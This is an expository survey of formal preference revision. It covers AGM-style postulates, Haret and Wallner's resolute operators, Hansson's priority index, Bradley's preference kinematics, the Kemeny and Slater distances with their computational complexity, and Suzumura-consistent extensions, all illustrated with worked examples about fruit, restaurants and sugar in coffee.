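A **resolute** operator starts from a complete strict ranking and always returns another. To choose the new ranking, Haret and Wallner give the agent a second ranking, which orders the comparisons in her old ranking. They credit Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) with the idea that an agent should resolve conflicts among her preferences by her preferences over those preferences. The second ranking covers only comparisons between neighbours in the old ranking, since the rest follow by transitivity. The agent ranks one comparison above another if she holds it more intensely or is less willing to give it up.

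The operator starts with the new information and every old comparison that forms no cycle with it. It then goes through the neighbouring comparisons from the most to the least firmly held, adding each one unless it would complete a cycle.

Alice has three such comparisons: apple over pear, pear over orange, and orange over banana. Any two of them are compatible with banana over apple, but all three together are not. She therefore drops only the one she holds least firmly.

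| Held least firmly | New ranking | Old comparisons reversed |
|---|---|---|
| apple over pear | pear, orange, banana, apple | 3 |
| orange over banana | banana, apple, pear, orange | 3 |
| pear over orange | orange, banana, apple, pear | 4 |

The ranking in the last row is not a smallest edit. All three of the closest rankings keep pear over orange, but Alice gives up that preference because it matters least to her. This also reverses apple over orange and pear over banana. She may hold both very firmly, but the operator does not use them because they are not comparisons between neighbours. If strength of preference adds up along the ranking, apple over orange is stronger than pear over orange, so a smallest edit would have been better for her.

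Haret and Wallner propose four postulates for resolute revision:

1. The result uses only the new information, the agent's old comparisons and what follows from these.
2. If the new information is itself cyclic, nothing changes.
3. Wording makes no difference.
4. If the result of one revision already fits a second piece of information, revising by both together gives the same result.

The second representation theorem states that an operator satisfies these postulates exactly when some ranking of neighbouring comparisons generates it by the procedure above. The ranking can be recovered by revising by information that allows either of two comparisons to survive, but not both, and seeing which one does. For example, to test apple over pear against orange over banana, Alice learns that pear is better than orange and banana is better than apple. If she moves to banana, apple, pear, orange, she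 holds apple over pear more firmly. If she moves to pear, orange, banana, apple, she holds orange over banana more firmly.

However, the test has a third possible outcome. The ranking pear, banana, apple, orange fits the information but keeps neither of the two comparisons. Haret and Wallner noticed this problem in an earlier version of the work, *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021), and excluded such results by letting the agent build only on neighbouring comparisons. The first postulate of the 2022 version drops this restriction, and the theorem as stated then fails for four or more options. Suppose Alice always moves to one of the closest rankings and breaks ties by a fixed list of all rankings, with pear, banana, apple, orange at the top. She satisfies all four postulates, but no ranking of her three neighbouring comparisons would make her choose pear, banana, apple, orange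 when she learns only that bananas are better than apples. So an agent can revise coherently, and always reach a single answer, without ranking her own comparisons.

### Whether the agent's values endorse the edit

In the resolute model, Alice's present values support an edit if it gives up the comparisons she ranks lowest. How much that support matters depends on where the ranking comes from.

If an observer infers the ranking from Alice's edits, the ranking can't also justify them, because any edit she makes will count as endorsed if it fits with the edits she would make in other cases. Haret and Wallner say in the 2021 version that they aim only to make sure that the agent chooses coherently, not to settle which choice is right. A rule can be coherent without reflecting anyone's values. For example, one of their two sample operators gives higher priority to comparisons that stand higher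 in the old ranking, so in the fruit case Alice always gives up her preference for orange over banana, whatever she feels about oranges.

A ranking can justify an edit only if it exists before the edit and comes from some other source. Haret and Wallner suggest ranking preferences by intensity, and they treat "more intensely held" and "less eagerly given up" as the same thing. But the two can differ. A smoker may strongly prefer a cigarette to a walk and be glad to lose that preference. If she learns something that forces her to give up either this preference or a mild one for tea over coffee, ranking by intensity would keep her preference for the cigarette. Ranking by reluctance would remove it, and only that ranking gives her a reason to call the result her own choice.

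An agent may also have no definite ranking of her comparisons by how firmly she holds them. The 2021 version allows ties, and if tied comparisons can't all be added together, the operator adds none of them. If Alice holds her three neighbouring comparisons equally firmly, she ends up with only banana over apple. If she can't say which of two comparisons she holds more firmly, and doesn't hold them equally firmly either, the model gives no result, because it assumes that any two comparisons are either ranked or tied. It also can't repair a cycle in the ranking without a further ranking of the comparisons that make up the first.

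Even a well-founded ranking of comparisons reflects only the agent's priorities before the edit. The model gives each ranking of the options its own ranking of neighbouring comparisons, and it places no condition on how the ranking of comparisons changes when the ranking of options does. Suppose Alice gives up apple over pear because she cares more about pear over orange, and her ranking becomes pear, orange, banana, apple. Her new ranking of comparisons may put pear over orange last, making it the first preference she gives up at the next conflict.

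## How revising preferences differs from revising beliefs

AGM theory and the preference models based on it both begin with a sentence that the agent must accept. With preferences, that sentence often describes only the result of the change, not its cause. For example, a diner eats a very good meal, or gets ill after a bad one, and later notices that she now prefers the Chinese restaurant.

### From experience to sentence

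The **primary input** to a preference change is whatever acts on the agent, such as a meal, an illness or an advertisement. It often involves no words. The **secondary input** is a sentence that describes the effect on her preferences, such as "Chinese is better than Afghan". Hansson's operations start from the secondary input.

Some primary inputs are purely physical. Eating varies with blood sugar, sexual behaviour varies with hormone levels, and many habits change with age. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* counts these correlations as evidence that people's preferences really change, though people can often resist these physical influences.

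Belief revision also has to turn experience into sentences, since seeing a bird is not a linguistic event. But "the bird is black" records most of what the sighting tells an observer about the bird, whereas "Chinese is better than Afghan" may record only a small part of how a meal affected the diner. Suppose the meal was so good that she now prefers Chinese to both of the other cuisines. If she enters only the comparison with Afghan, one of the two closest rankings still has Bangladeshi above Chinese, a preference she no longer holds. If she enters both comparisons, the only closest ranking is Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi. The edit still changes four pairs, but her fuller description of the experience removes the tie.

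### Which option has moved

Hansson's priority index determines whether the diner moves Chinese up or Afghan down. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* reports that Hansson considers priorities unsuitable for revising preferences, because either option could move. Grüne-Yanoff, however, calls Hansson's rule "prioritised revision" and defines it.

The two accounts are compatible if "priorities" means something different in each. In belief revision, the agent already ranks her beliefs by entrenchment and applies that ranking to whatever she learns. In Hansson's account, priorities among comparisons come with each input and can differ from one revision to the next. The encyclopedia's *Preferences*, which Hansson wrote with Grüne-Yanoff, similarly suggests that the input should specify which option is to move. So the claim that he finds priorities unsuitable is true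 only of priorities fixed in advance.

The restaurant example shows why a fixed ranking of comparisons would fail. If the diner always holds Afghan over Bangladeshi more firmly than Bangladeshi over Chinese, then whenever she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan, she gives up Bangladeshi over Chinese and ends with Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi. That is sensible if she has discovered Chinese food. It is strange if she has grown tired of Afghan food, because she still likes Bangladeshi and Chinese food as much as ever, yet she has reversed her preference between them and kept Afghan above Bangladeshi. Haret and Wallner's resolute operator has the same weakness, because its ranking of comparisons depends only on the old preferences. Under it, Alice would give up the same comparison whether she had learned something good about bananas or something bad about apples.

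The diner can put the missing information into the sentence by listing the old preferences she wants to keep. Revising by "Chinese is better than Afghan, and Afghan is better than Bangladeshi" gives the same result as loosening Chinese. The sentence can't be "I have gone off Afghan food", because that compares her present taste with her past taste, and the model's language contains only comparisons between options at one time. When there are many options, the index is much shorter than a list of preferences to keep. If the lunch regular with 23 dishes comes to prefer the last to the first because he has acquired a taste for the last, loosening that one dish preserves all 231 comparisons among the others.

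### Preferences that change because beliefs do

In *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, Lang and van der Torre question whether a theory of preference change can leave out beliefs. They argue that information an agent receives from the world or from other people primarily affects her beliefs, and often affects her preferences only by changing those beliefs.

Their main example is a person who wants to eat the sushi on a plate, learns that it was made with old fish, and no longer wants to. They describe the situation by four states, according to whether the person eats and whether the fish is fresh. The person's preferences rank the states in this order:

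1. eating fresh sushi
2. not eating, whether the fish is fresh or old
3. eating old sushi

A second ranking orders the same states by plausibility. At first, the states with fresh fish are more plausible than the others. A person prefers eating to not eating if they prefer the most plausible state in which they eat to the most plausible state in which they don't. While the fish seems fresh, they are comparing eating fresh sushi with not eating, and they prefer to eat. After the news, the most plausible state in which they eat is one with old fish, so they prefer not to eat.

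The preference for eating has reversed, but the ranking of the four states has not changed, so the size of the edit, measured on those states, is zero. Lang and van der Torre acknowledge that this depends on the language used to describe the case, since a model that included eating but not freshness would have to represent the news as a change in the ranking.

They treat a change in the weather similarly. Someone who wanted a walk on a fine afternoon no longer wants one when it starts to rain, but has preferred a dry walk to staying in, and staying in to a wet walk, all along. They don't explain every change this way. When someone grows tired of a favourite mustard, their taste has changed, even if they have learned nothing new about the mustard.

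In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that stable preferences, together with changes in information about prices and income, could explain addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing. According to the encyclopedia's *Preferences*, economists largely stopped discussing preference change as a result. The entry casts doubt on whether changes in belief can explain so much, because formal models of belief-driven preference change need strong assumptions. For example, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's 1977 model requires that the agent's evaluation of fully described possible worlds never change.

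A defender of stable preferences could reply that the mustard eater always valued the three-hundredth helping less than the first, so her preferences haven't changed now that she has reached it. That is plausible when the cause is boredom, but less so when it is hormones or age, unless the agent's original preferences already covered what she would want in every later condition of her body.

### Bradley's preference kinematics

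Richard Bradley's model, which Grüne-Yanoff compares with Hansson's, allows beliefs and tastes to change together. It represents the agent by two functions. The probability p(X) is her degree of belief that X is true, and the desirability v(X) measures how much she would welcome X. A change starts in a **partition**, a set of mutually exclusive possibilities A₁, A₂, … that cover every case. The agent gives these possibilities new probabilities, new desirabilities or both, and the model works out what follows for everything else. With primes for the values after the change, the rule is:

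v′(X) = Σᵢ [v(X and Aᵢ) + v′(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × p′(Aᵢ given X)

To calculate the new desirability of X, the rule takes the old desirability of X combined with each possibility, adds the change in that possibility's desirability, and averages the results by the new probabilities. Preferences conditional on a possibility must stay the same. If the diner prefers duck to noodles supposing that she eats Chinese, she must still prefer duck on that supposition after the revision.

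In the sushi case the partition is "fresh" and "old", and only the probabilities change. Suppose eating fresh sushi is worth 10, eating old sushi −20, and not eating 0. While the person is 90 per cent sure the fish is fresh, eating is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Once they are certain it is old, eating is worth −20.

If only tastes change, the rule reduces to:

v′(X) = v(X) + Σᵢ [v′(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × p(Aᵢ given X)

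Suppose an evening in the old town has a 70 per cent chance of ending at the Chinese restaurant and a 30 per cent chance of ending at the Afghan one. If Chinese food gains 2 units of desirability and Afghan food loses 1, the evening gains 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. Hansson's model has no such step because it contains no probabilities.

The rule doesn't help with the three restaurants, though, because they are themselves the partition. When X is "Bangladeshi", the probability of Bangladeshi given X is 1 and that of the other two is 0. The formula then says only that the new desirability of Bangladeshi food equals the new desirability of Bangladeshi food. The diner has to supply all three new values herself, and her new preference requires only that Chinese end up above Afghan. If the old values were 3 for Afghan, 2 for Bangladeshi and 1 for Chinese, each of these would do:

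| Afghan | Bangladeshi | Chinese | New ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan |

The last row reverses all three of her old preferences, and Hansson's rule excludes it. Bradley's model does not, because it does not require the agent to keep her other preferences. His formula cannot exclude any change by itself, because for any two states of an agent, there is some partition on which the formula leads from the first to the second.

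Grüne-Yanoff concludes that the Bayesian model assumes an answer to the question that preference revision is supposed to answer. The lunch regular who changes his mind about two dishes wants to know what this means for the other 21, but the model requires him to re-evaluate the whole menu first. Grüne-Yanoff explores one remedy, adding a measure of distance between desirability functions.

He also concedes that his comparison puts Bradley's model at a disadvantage, since it was meant for richer inputs. The diner often has such an input. If she knows that only Chinese has changed, its value must rise above 3, which gives the ranking in the first row. If only Afghan has changed, its value must fall below 1, which gives the ranking in the second. Hansson's index selects the same rankings from this information. If both have changed, the index leaves a tie between those two rankings, whereas Bradley's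 model can reach any of the three, but only because the diner supplies how much each value has changed.

### What preferences answer to

Someone who believes that a trapped bird is white must give up that belief on learning that it is black. A preference can survive learning that the world doesn't match it, so someone who would rather it were dry can still prefer dry weather after learning that it is raining. Lang and van der Torre's postulates include that a preference for something should survive learning that it is true, and also learning that it is false. They prove that both postulates hold if the agent compares the most plausible states in which the thing is true with the most plausible states in which it is false, and the new information doesn't change the relative plausibility of the states within either group.

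Beliefs and preferences differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while desires are directed at making the world fit them. The encyclopedia's *Preferences* describes the Humean position, named after David Hume, which is built on this difference. Humeans hold that reason can criticise a preference only if it conflicts with the agent's other preferences or rests on a false belief, as when someone prefers a toothpaste because she wrongly thinks it prevents cavities. Opponents hold that some or all preferences are a kind of belief, perhaps about what is good, and so are open to the same criticism as beliefs. Humeans reply that this view is incompatible with Bayesian decision theory.

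The dispute affects how to interpret a tie between equally small repairs. If an agent can't tell whether to give up "all European swans are white" or "the bird comes from Sweden", she can look for a ring on the bird's leg, since at least one of the sentences is false and evidence may show which. If preferences are beliefs about value, one of the diner's two closest rankings may likewise be mistaken, and she can treat the smallest edit as a first guess. If the Humeans are right and her preferences rest on no false belief, neither ranking is mistaken. She may later prefer one of them, but that would be another change of taste and wouldn't show that she had chosen wrongly.

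Preferences that an agent adopts for the sake of order may also not be genuine. The philosopher Elijah Millgram describes a car salesman who makes himself want the useless extras his brand offers, because wanting them helps him sell them. When he loses the job and the dealer offers him a car with all of them, he remembers how he came to want them and doesn't act on the preference. Millgram concludes that the preference was never genuine, because it lacked the supporting commitments that real preferences come with.

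The diner who reverses her preference for Afghan over Bangladeshi food to stay consistent has more reason than the salesman to take the result seriously. Her new preference follows from two others she holds, Bangladeshi over Chinese and Chinese over Afghan. But she could have kept Afghan over Bangladeshi and reversed Bangladeshi over Chinese, and her other preferences would have supported that equally well. If she randomly chose which preference to reverse and remembers doing so, she has some reason to treat the result as lightly as the salesman treats his.

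### The AGM postulates

Revised preferences, like revised beliefs, must be consistent, but logic alone doesn't define consistency for preferences. "Afghan is better than Bangladeshi, Bangladeshi than Chinese, and Chinese than Afghan" is inconsistent only if preferences must be acyclic. The theorist has to choose such requirements, and revision is guaranteed to produce a consistent result only if the input satisfies them.

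**Success** carries over to preferences as a condition on the agent's commitments, in Levi's sense. It describes how people actually change their preferences less well than how they change their beliefs. Grüne-Yanoff points out that someone may accept that she should give up a preference that comes from appetite or addiction, commit herself to doing so, and find that it still influences her choices.

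**Vacuity** holds in Hansson's model, where adopting a preference the agent already has changes nothing. It can fail when the input is a belief. Lang and van der Torre give an abstract counterexample that fits the following story. A woman expects the cleaner to come this morning and the flat to be clean by noon. If the cleaner stayed away, she would expect it to be dirty. She would most like a clean flat without paying for the cleaner, then a clean flat with the cleaner, then a dirty flat without the cleaner, and last a dirty flat with the cleaner to pay. She therefore prefers that the cleaner come. Then her flatmate assures her that the flat will be clean by noon whatever happens. She already believed that it would be clean, and she still expects the cleaner, but she now prefers that the cleaner stay away, because she no longer thinks the flat would then be dirty. Lang and van der Torre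 show that preferences do not change if learning something already believed leaves the whole plausibility ranking unchanged.

Irrelevance of wording is the AGM postulate that most clearly needs amending. In preference logic, "Chinese is better than Afghan" and "Afghan is worse than Chinese" are the same sentence, so AGM would require them to have the same effect. But a diner who has discovered Chinese food might say the first, and one who is tired of Afghan food the second, and their rankings should change differently. Hansson's model can allow for this difference only by weakening the postulate, so that equivalent sentences must have the same effect when they come with the same priority index.

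## Measuring the size of an edit and repairing cycles

The coffee drinker prefers one lump of sugar to two, two to three, and three to one. She has no new preference to add, so she needs consolidation rather than revision.

### Consolidation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, Hansson introduced consolidation in 1991. In consolidation, an agent removes enough of her more dispensable beliefs to make the rest consistent, which amounts to contracting by a contradiction.

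An agent can't consolidate an inconsistent AGM belief set. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so every inconsistent belief set contains all sentences. Someone who believes that a bird is both white and not white therefore has the same belief set as someone who believes that Cleopatra both had a child and had none, and neither can tell from that set which beliefs caused the contradiction. This is why consolidation applies to **belief bases**, which contain only the beliefs an agent holds independently, not those that merely follow from them. Inconsistent bases can differ from one another, so the agent can still see which sentences clash.

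A preference relation is more like a base. The coffee drinker's cycle commits her to nothing about cakes, and it differs from the opposite cycle, in which she prefers two lumps to one, three to two, and one to three. Hansson's preference states must obey the postulates, so they can't contain a cyclic relation. But we can count the differences between any two relations, cyclic or not, so she can move to the closest relation that obeys the postulates.

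Alechina and colleagues adapt consolidation in a way that loses part of this advantage. To revise by several preferences at once, their agent first adds everything that follows by transitivity, then removes as few comparisons as she can to eliminate the contradiction. Their rules don't let her infer arbitrary conclusions from a contradiction, so her views on cakes are unaffected. Within the cycle, however, transitivity makes every cup better than every other, and the opposite cycle leads to the same result. All six strict rankings of the cups are then equally small repairs, even though three of them reverse two of the preferences she started with. She therefore does better to measure the edit from her original comparisons.

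Revision also has to keep the new preference, while consolidation can drop it. If the diner consolidated the cycle, she could give up her new preference for Chinese food over Afghan and return to her old ranking.

### The Kemeny distance

Economists call the pair-count distance the Kemeny distance, after John Kemeny, who in 1959 gave five conditions that single it out. Can and Storcken (2013), in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*, state them as follows:

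- **Metric conditions**: distances are never negative, only identical preferences are at distance zero, the distance is the same in both directions, and no detour is shorter than the direct route.
- **Betweenness**: suppose a relation contains everything that two others have in common, and nothing that both of them lack. Then its distances to those two add up to the distance between them.
- **Neutrality**: renaming the options changes no distance.
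- **Normalization**: the smallest distance between two different preferences is 1.
- **Reducibility**: options that two rankings place identically at the top or the bottom make no difference.

Can and Storcken prove that reducibility follows from the other four. The first step of their proof shows that a swap at the top of a ranking has the same length as a swap at the bottom. There are two ways to turn the ranking x, y, z into z, y, x by swapping neighbours: top, bottom, top or bottom, top, bottom. Every ranking on the way lies between the two ends, so by betweenness both routes have the same total length. If a top swap has length t and a bottom swap has length b, then t + b + t = b + t + b, so t = b.

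The theorem covers only complete and transitive preferences, so it does not apply to a cycle. But the conditions also make sense for all relations, where they single out the same formula even more easily. If a relation lacks two ordered pairs, p and q, then adding p and then q must have the same total size as adding q and then p. Moving from the relation with only p added to the relation with only q added must also have the same total size whether the path goes through the relation with neither pair or the relation with both. Together these equations imply that adding p has the same size whether or not q is present. Neutrality then implies that adding any pair has the same size. Anyone who accepts the four conditions for cyclic relations must therefore measure an edit by the number of pairs it changes.

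Betweenness is the condition to doubt. In *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, Nishimura and Ok (2023) compare preferences by the choices they lead to. Suppose someone ranks five options. Swapping the top two changes two ordered pairs, and so does swapping the bottom two. But the top swap changes her choice from eight menus, while the bottom swap changes it only from the menu that contains just those two options. Nishimura and Ok's **top-difference** measure counts, across all menus, the options that are best according to one preference but not the other. The measure is 16 for the top swap and 2 for the bottom swap.

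This measure violates betweenness. With three options, swapping the top two costs 4 and swapping the bottom two costs 2, so the two routes from x, y, z to z, y, x have lengths 10 and 8. An agent who cares mostly about what she will choose has little reason to require the two lengths to be equal.

The two measures can still give the same result. Alice ranked apple, pear, orange, banana, in that order, and then came to prefer bananas to apples. Three rankings tied as the closest by pair count. Each of them changes her choice from seven of the eleven menus with at least two fruits, and every other ranking with banana above apple changes more, so the same three also tie when we count menus.

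### A cycle of three options

Let A, B and C be the cups with one, two and three lumps. The coffee drinker prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If her preferences need only be acyclic, she can repair them by dropping any one of the three comparisons or weakening it to indifference, which changes only one pair.

If her preferences must be transitive, dropping one pair is not enough, because the two comparisons she keeps imply the reverse of the one she drops. The closest transitive relations are at distance 2 from the cycle, and there are six of them. Three are rankings without ties, each of which reverses one of her comparisons. The other three keep one of her comparisons and drop the other two. If her preferences must also be complete, which not everyone accepts, only the three rankings remain, since a complete ranking with ties changes at least three pairs.

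No neutral measure makes one of the three rankings closer to the cycle than the others. Renaming A as B, B as C, and C as A leaves the cycle unchanged but turns each ranking into another of the three, so a neutral measure must put all three at the same distance from the cycle. This is true of both the top-difference measure and pair counting. To break the tie, the coffee drinker needs information that her comparisons don't contain.

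One candidate is the strength of each preference. Suppose she would pay 4 cents to have A rather than B, 6 cents to have B rather than C, and 20 cents to have C rather than A. Each changed pair then adds the strength of the preference between its two cups to the size of the edit, so reversing a preference adds twice its strength.

| Repair | Result | Pairs changed | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
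| Reverse A over B | B, C, A | 2 | 8 |
| Reverse B over C | C, A, B | 2 | 12 |
| Reverse C over A | A, B, C | 2 | 40 |
| Keep only C over A | two gaps | 2 | 10 |
| Keep only B over C | two gaps | 2 | 24 |
| Keep only A over B | two gaps | 2 | 26 |

The smallest repair reverses her weakest preference, and she ends up liking two lumps best. If one preference in a cycle of three is weaker than both of the others, reversing it is the only smallest transitive repair. If A over B and B over C were equally weak, she could reverse either of them or keep only C over A, and these three repairs would again tie for smallest.

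Weights can also depend on how often a menu comes up, instead of on how strong a preference is. *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations* (2022), which introduced Nishimura and Ok's measure, allows some menus to count for more than others. If the café usually offers only cups with one or two lumps, A over B is the preference she uses most. Weighting menus by frequency would protect that preference, even though it is the one she would pay least to satisfy.

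Adding up strengths can also produce a different repair from ranking them. Suppose the coffee drinker also considers a cup of tea, D. She prefers B to D and D to A, and doesn't rank C against D. A over B now belongs to two cycles, A, B, C and A, B, D. Let A over B have strength 5, B over C and B over D strength 4 each, and C over A and D over A strength 3 each. She can make her preferences acyclic by dropping A over B, for a total loss of 5, or by dropping both C over A and D over A, for a total loss of 6. Minimizing the total loss therefore means dropping her strongest preference. A procedure like Haret and Wallner's, which works down from the strongest preference, would keep A over B and drop C over A and D over A. Adding up makes sense only if two weak preferences can together outweigh a stronger one, and an agent may reject that for some of her preferences.

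### Larger sets of options

With more options, cycles overlap and one can no longer find the smallest repair by inspection. Suppose an agent strictly prefers one option to the other in every pair. If each option is a point and each preference is an arrow to the less preferred option, the result is a **tournament**. A **Slater order** is a ranking that reverses as few arrows as possible. A **feedback arc set** is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle.

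Finding a Slater order is the same task as finding the smallest feedback arc set, as Madarasi (2026) explains in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*. In any ranking, the arrows that point up form a feedback arc set, because the remaining arrows all point down and can't form a cycle. Conversely, once the agent has removed a feedback arc set, she can rank the options so that every remaining arrow points down, and only removed arrows can point up. The smallest acyclic repair and the nearest ranking therefore give up the same number of comparisons, but the ranking changes twice as many pairs because the agent has to reverse those comparisons instead of dropping them.

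The **Kemeny problem** is to find the ranking with the smallest total distance to several given rankings, which may come from different voters or from one agent who ranks the options by several criteria. Madarasi shows that it amounts to a weighted version of the Slater problem. The arrow between each pair of options follows the majority and is weighted by the size of the majority's lead, and the best ranking minimizes the total weight of the arrows it reverses. An agent who weights her own preferences by strength faces the same kind of calculation. When all the weights are equal, the Kemeny and Slater problems have the same solutions.

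Both problems are hard to compute:

- **Finding a nearest ranking** is NP-hard for tournaments, as *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) reports. Madarasi proves that the Kemeny problem is hard even for three rankings. (Peters independently proved the same result, starting from a reduction found by the AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra.)
- **Checking a proposed ranking** is hard too. *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (2021) shows that deciding whether a given ranking is a Slater order is coNP-complete. An agent can quickly count how many of her preferences the ranking reverses, and a better ranking would prove at once that it isn't the nearest. But there is no known fast way to confirm that no better one exists.
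- **Finding out what comes first** is at least as hard. *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (2021) considers whether a given option is at the top of some Slater order. An algorithm could settle this quickly if it had the answers to a batch of NP problems, all chosen in advance, and the question is as hard as any that one can settle in this way.

Alechina and colleagues proved that giving up several comparisons at once is hard for indifference and for weak preference. The Slater results show that strict preferences are no easier once they contain cycles.

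These results often matter less than they seem to for one person's preferences, because they concern the worst case as the number of options grows. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible rankings, and a computer can try them all in seconds. The agent can also repair each group of overlapping cycles separately, because comparisons between different groups belong to no cycle. The lunch regular would have to settle for an approximate answer only if his preferences among his 23 dishes were very tangled.

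### Comparisons or desirabilities

When an agent has numerical desirabilities as well as comparisons, the size of an edit can be measured in other ways. Grüne-Yanoff compares three measures on an agent who ranks A, B, C, D, with equal steps in desirability between neighbours, and then comes to prefer C to A. Twelve of the 24 possible rankings contain the new preference. He scores each of the twelve by the number of ordered pairs that change, the number of options whose desirability the agent has to reassign, and the total shift in desirability. The last column gives the number of places that the options move, which is proportional to the total shift because the steps are equal.

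| New ranking | Pairs changed | Desirabilities reassigned | Places moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B, D | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| B, C, A, D | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| C, B, A, D | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B, C, D, A | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| C, A, D, B | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| B, D, C, A | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| C, B, D, A | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| C, D, A, B | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| D, B, C, A | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| D, C, A, B | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| C, D, B, A | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| D, C, B, A | 12 | 3 | 8 |

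All three measures put C, A, B, D and B, C, A, D among the closest rankings, but they differ on which others are equally close. By reassigned desirabilities, B, C, D, A is just as close because only A moves, though moving it from top to bottom reverses three preferences. By total shift, C, B, A, D is just as close because A and C trade places and the others stay where they are, though this also reverses three preferences.

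Grüne-Yanoff prefers to count changed comparisons, partly because the two rankings closest by this count are exactly those among the closest on both other measures, and the most distant ranking is likewise the one among the most distant on both. He also thinks the burden of a revision depends on how many comparisons change, since the agent has to work out each adjustment and then follow it.

How far the measures agree depends on the example. Suppose instead that the agent comes to prefer D to A, as when Alice changes her mind about bananas and apples. Three rankings are then closest by pair count: D, A, B, C; B, C, D, A; and B, D, A, C. The first two each require one new desirability, and the third requires two. By total shift, eight of the twelve rankings that contain the new preference tie for closest. Only D, A, B, C and B, C, D, A are therefore closest by both total shift and number of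 new desirabilities, and pair counting adds B, D, A, C, on which those two measures disagree.

The appeal to cost is stronger, but it supports weighted counting better than plain counting. An agent who wants to keep costs low should reverse several mild preferences rather than try to give up an appetite or an addiction, which Grüne-Yanoff himself says is hard to do.

What an agent has to change also depends on how she stores her preferences. Suppose the lunch regular gets food poisoning from his favourite dish and moves it to the bottom of his list, reversing 22 comparisons. He has changed only one rating if he remembers a rating for each dish, but he may have many verdicts to correct if he remembers a separate one for each pair of dishes. Grüne-Yanoff accepts that counting reassigned desirabilities is most plausible if desirabilities are real items in the agent's mind. The number of reversed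 comparisons also depends on what the menu lists as separate dishes, so a duplicate entry can change it.

But measures based on desirability cannot be applied to an existing cycle. If the coffee drinker's preferences followed desirabilities, A would have to be more desirable than B, B than C, and C than A, so A would be more desirable than itself. That is impossible, so she has no earlier desirabilities from which to measure a change. Counting comparisons, with or without weights, is therefore better justified in consolidation than in revision.

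### Distance from observed choices

Economists often know what people chose and not what they prefer, so they measure how far a record of choices is from any consistent ranking. Two such measures correspond to different ideas of a smallest edit:

- The **Houtman–Maks index**, which goes back to a 1985 article by Martijn Houtman and J. A. H. Maks, depends on the smallest number of observations that one must discard so that a single ranking explains the rest.
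- The **swaps index**, which Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester proposed in 2015, starts with a ranking and counts, for each choice, the available options that the ranking places above the chosen one. The index is the smallest total that any ranking achieves, relative to the number of observations.

Suppose an economist watches the coffee drinker for ten mornings. On five of them the café offers one lump or two, and she takes one. On three it offers two or three, and she takes two. On the other two it offers one, two or three, and she takes three.

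| Ranking | Mornings to discard | Swaps |
|---|---|---|
| one, two, three | 2 | 4 |
| three, one, two | 3 | 3 |
| any other | 5 or more | 5 or more |

By the Houtman–Maks index, her choices are closest to the ranking one, two, three lumps, from best to worst, and the economist discards the two mornings when she took three. By the swaps index they are closest to three, one, two, because each of those two choices counts double against the first ranking. She passed over two cups that it ranks higher than the one she took.

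If the economist had instead watched her choose once from each pair of cups, the two indices would agree. Both would equal the number of preferences that the nearest ranking reverses, and that ranking would be a Slater order. Computing either index is therefore also NP-hard in general.

Apesteguia and Ballester propose the nearest ranking as a guide to the person's welfare, which is reasonable if the choices that don't fit it are slips. But both indices depend on how often each menu came up. If the café had offered the choice between two and three lumps on one morning instead of three mornings, both would select the ranking three, one, two, although the coffee drinker's tastes would be the same. An economist can accept this when describing her choices, but she has no reason to base which of her own preferences she gives up on what the café happened to offer.

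## Whether gaps in preferences need repair

If the coffee drinker breaks her cycle by dropping only her preference for three lumps over one, she is left with a gap between those two cups. Whether she has finished the repair depends on the standard her preferences must meet:

- **Completeness**: every gap is a defect, so she must go on until she has a view on every pair of cups.
- **Coherent extendability**: a gap is harmless if she could fill it, together with any others, and reach a complete and transitive ranking without giving up a preference she already has.

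She meets the weaker standard because she could fill the gap with a preference for one lump over three, the only preference that would work.

Most of decision theory assumes completeness. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, complain that under the orthodox theory, someone who can't compare two goods is therefore irrational and gets no further advice. The game theorist Robert Aumann, quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026), called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. Gustafsson cites a 1962 example of Aumann's in which someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if coffee is likely, and prefers the lottery if coffee is unlikely. She need not be indifferent at any exact probability, and may instead be unable to compare the two over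 a range of probabilities.

### The extension theorems

In 1930 Edward Szpilrajn proved that any transitive strict preference relation extends to a ranking of all the options, provided that it never places an option above itself. Gaps never stand in the way. But the theorem doesn't cover the coffee drinker, whose remaining preferences aren't transitive, or anyone who is indifferent between some options. Kotaro Suzumura introduced a condition in 1976 that covers both cases, now known as **Suzumura consistency**:

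if A₁ ≽ A₂ ≽ … ≽ Aₙ, then not Aₙ ≻ A₁

Suzumura proved that a relation extends to a complete and transitive ranking exactly when no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one.

Three options are enough to show why. Suppose an agent holds A ≽ B and B ≽ C but also C ≻ A. Any transitive ranking that keeps the two weak preferences must put A at least as high as C, so it can't keep C above A. Suppose instead that she has no such circle. Then she can build a ranking as follows:

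1. She adds whatever follows by transitivity. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, she adds A ≽ C. This could only weaken a strict preference for C over A, and that preference would have completed a circle.
2. If a gap remains, say between A and C, she fills it with A ≻ C. This creates a circle only if a chain of weak preferences already leads from C to A. But then she would have added C ≽ A in step 1, and there would be no gap.
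3. She repeats both steps until she has no gaps left.

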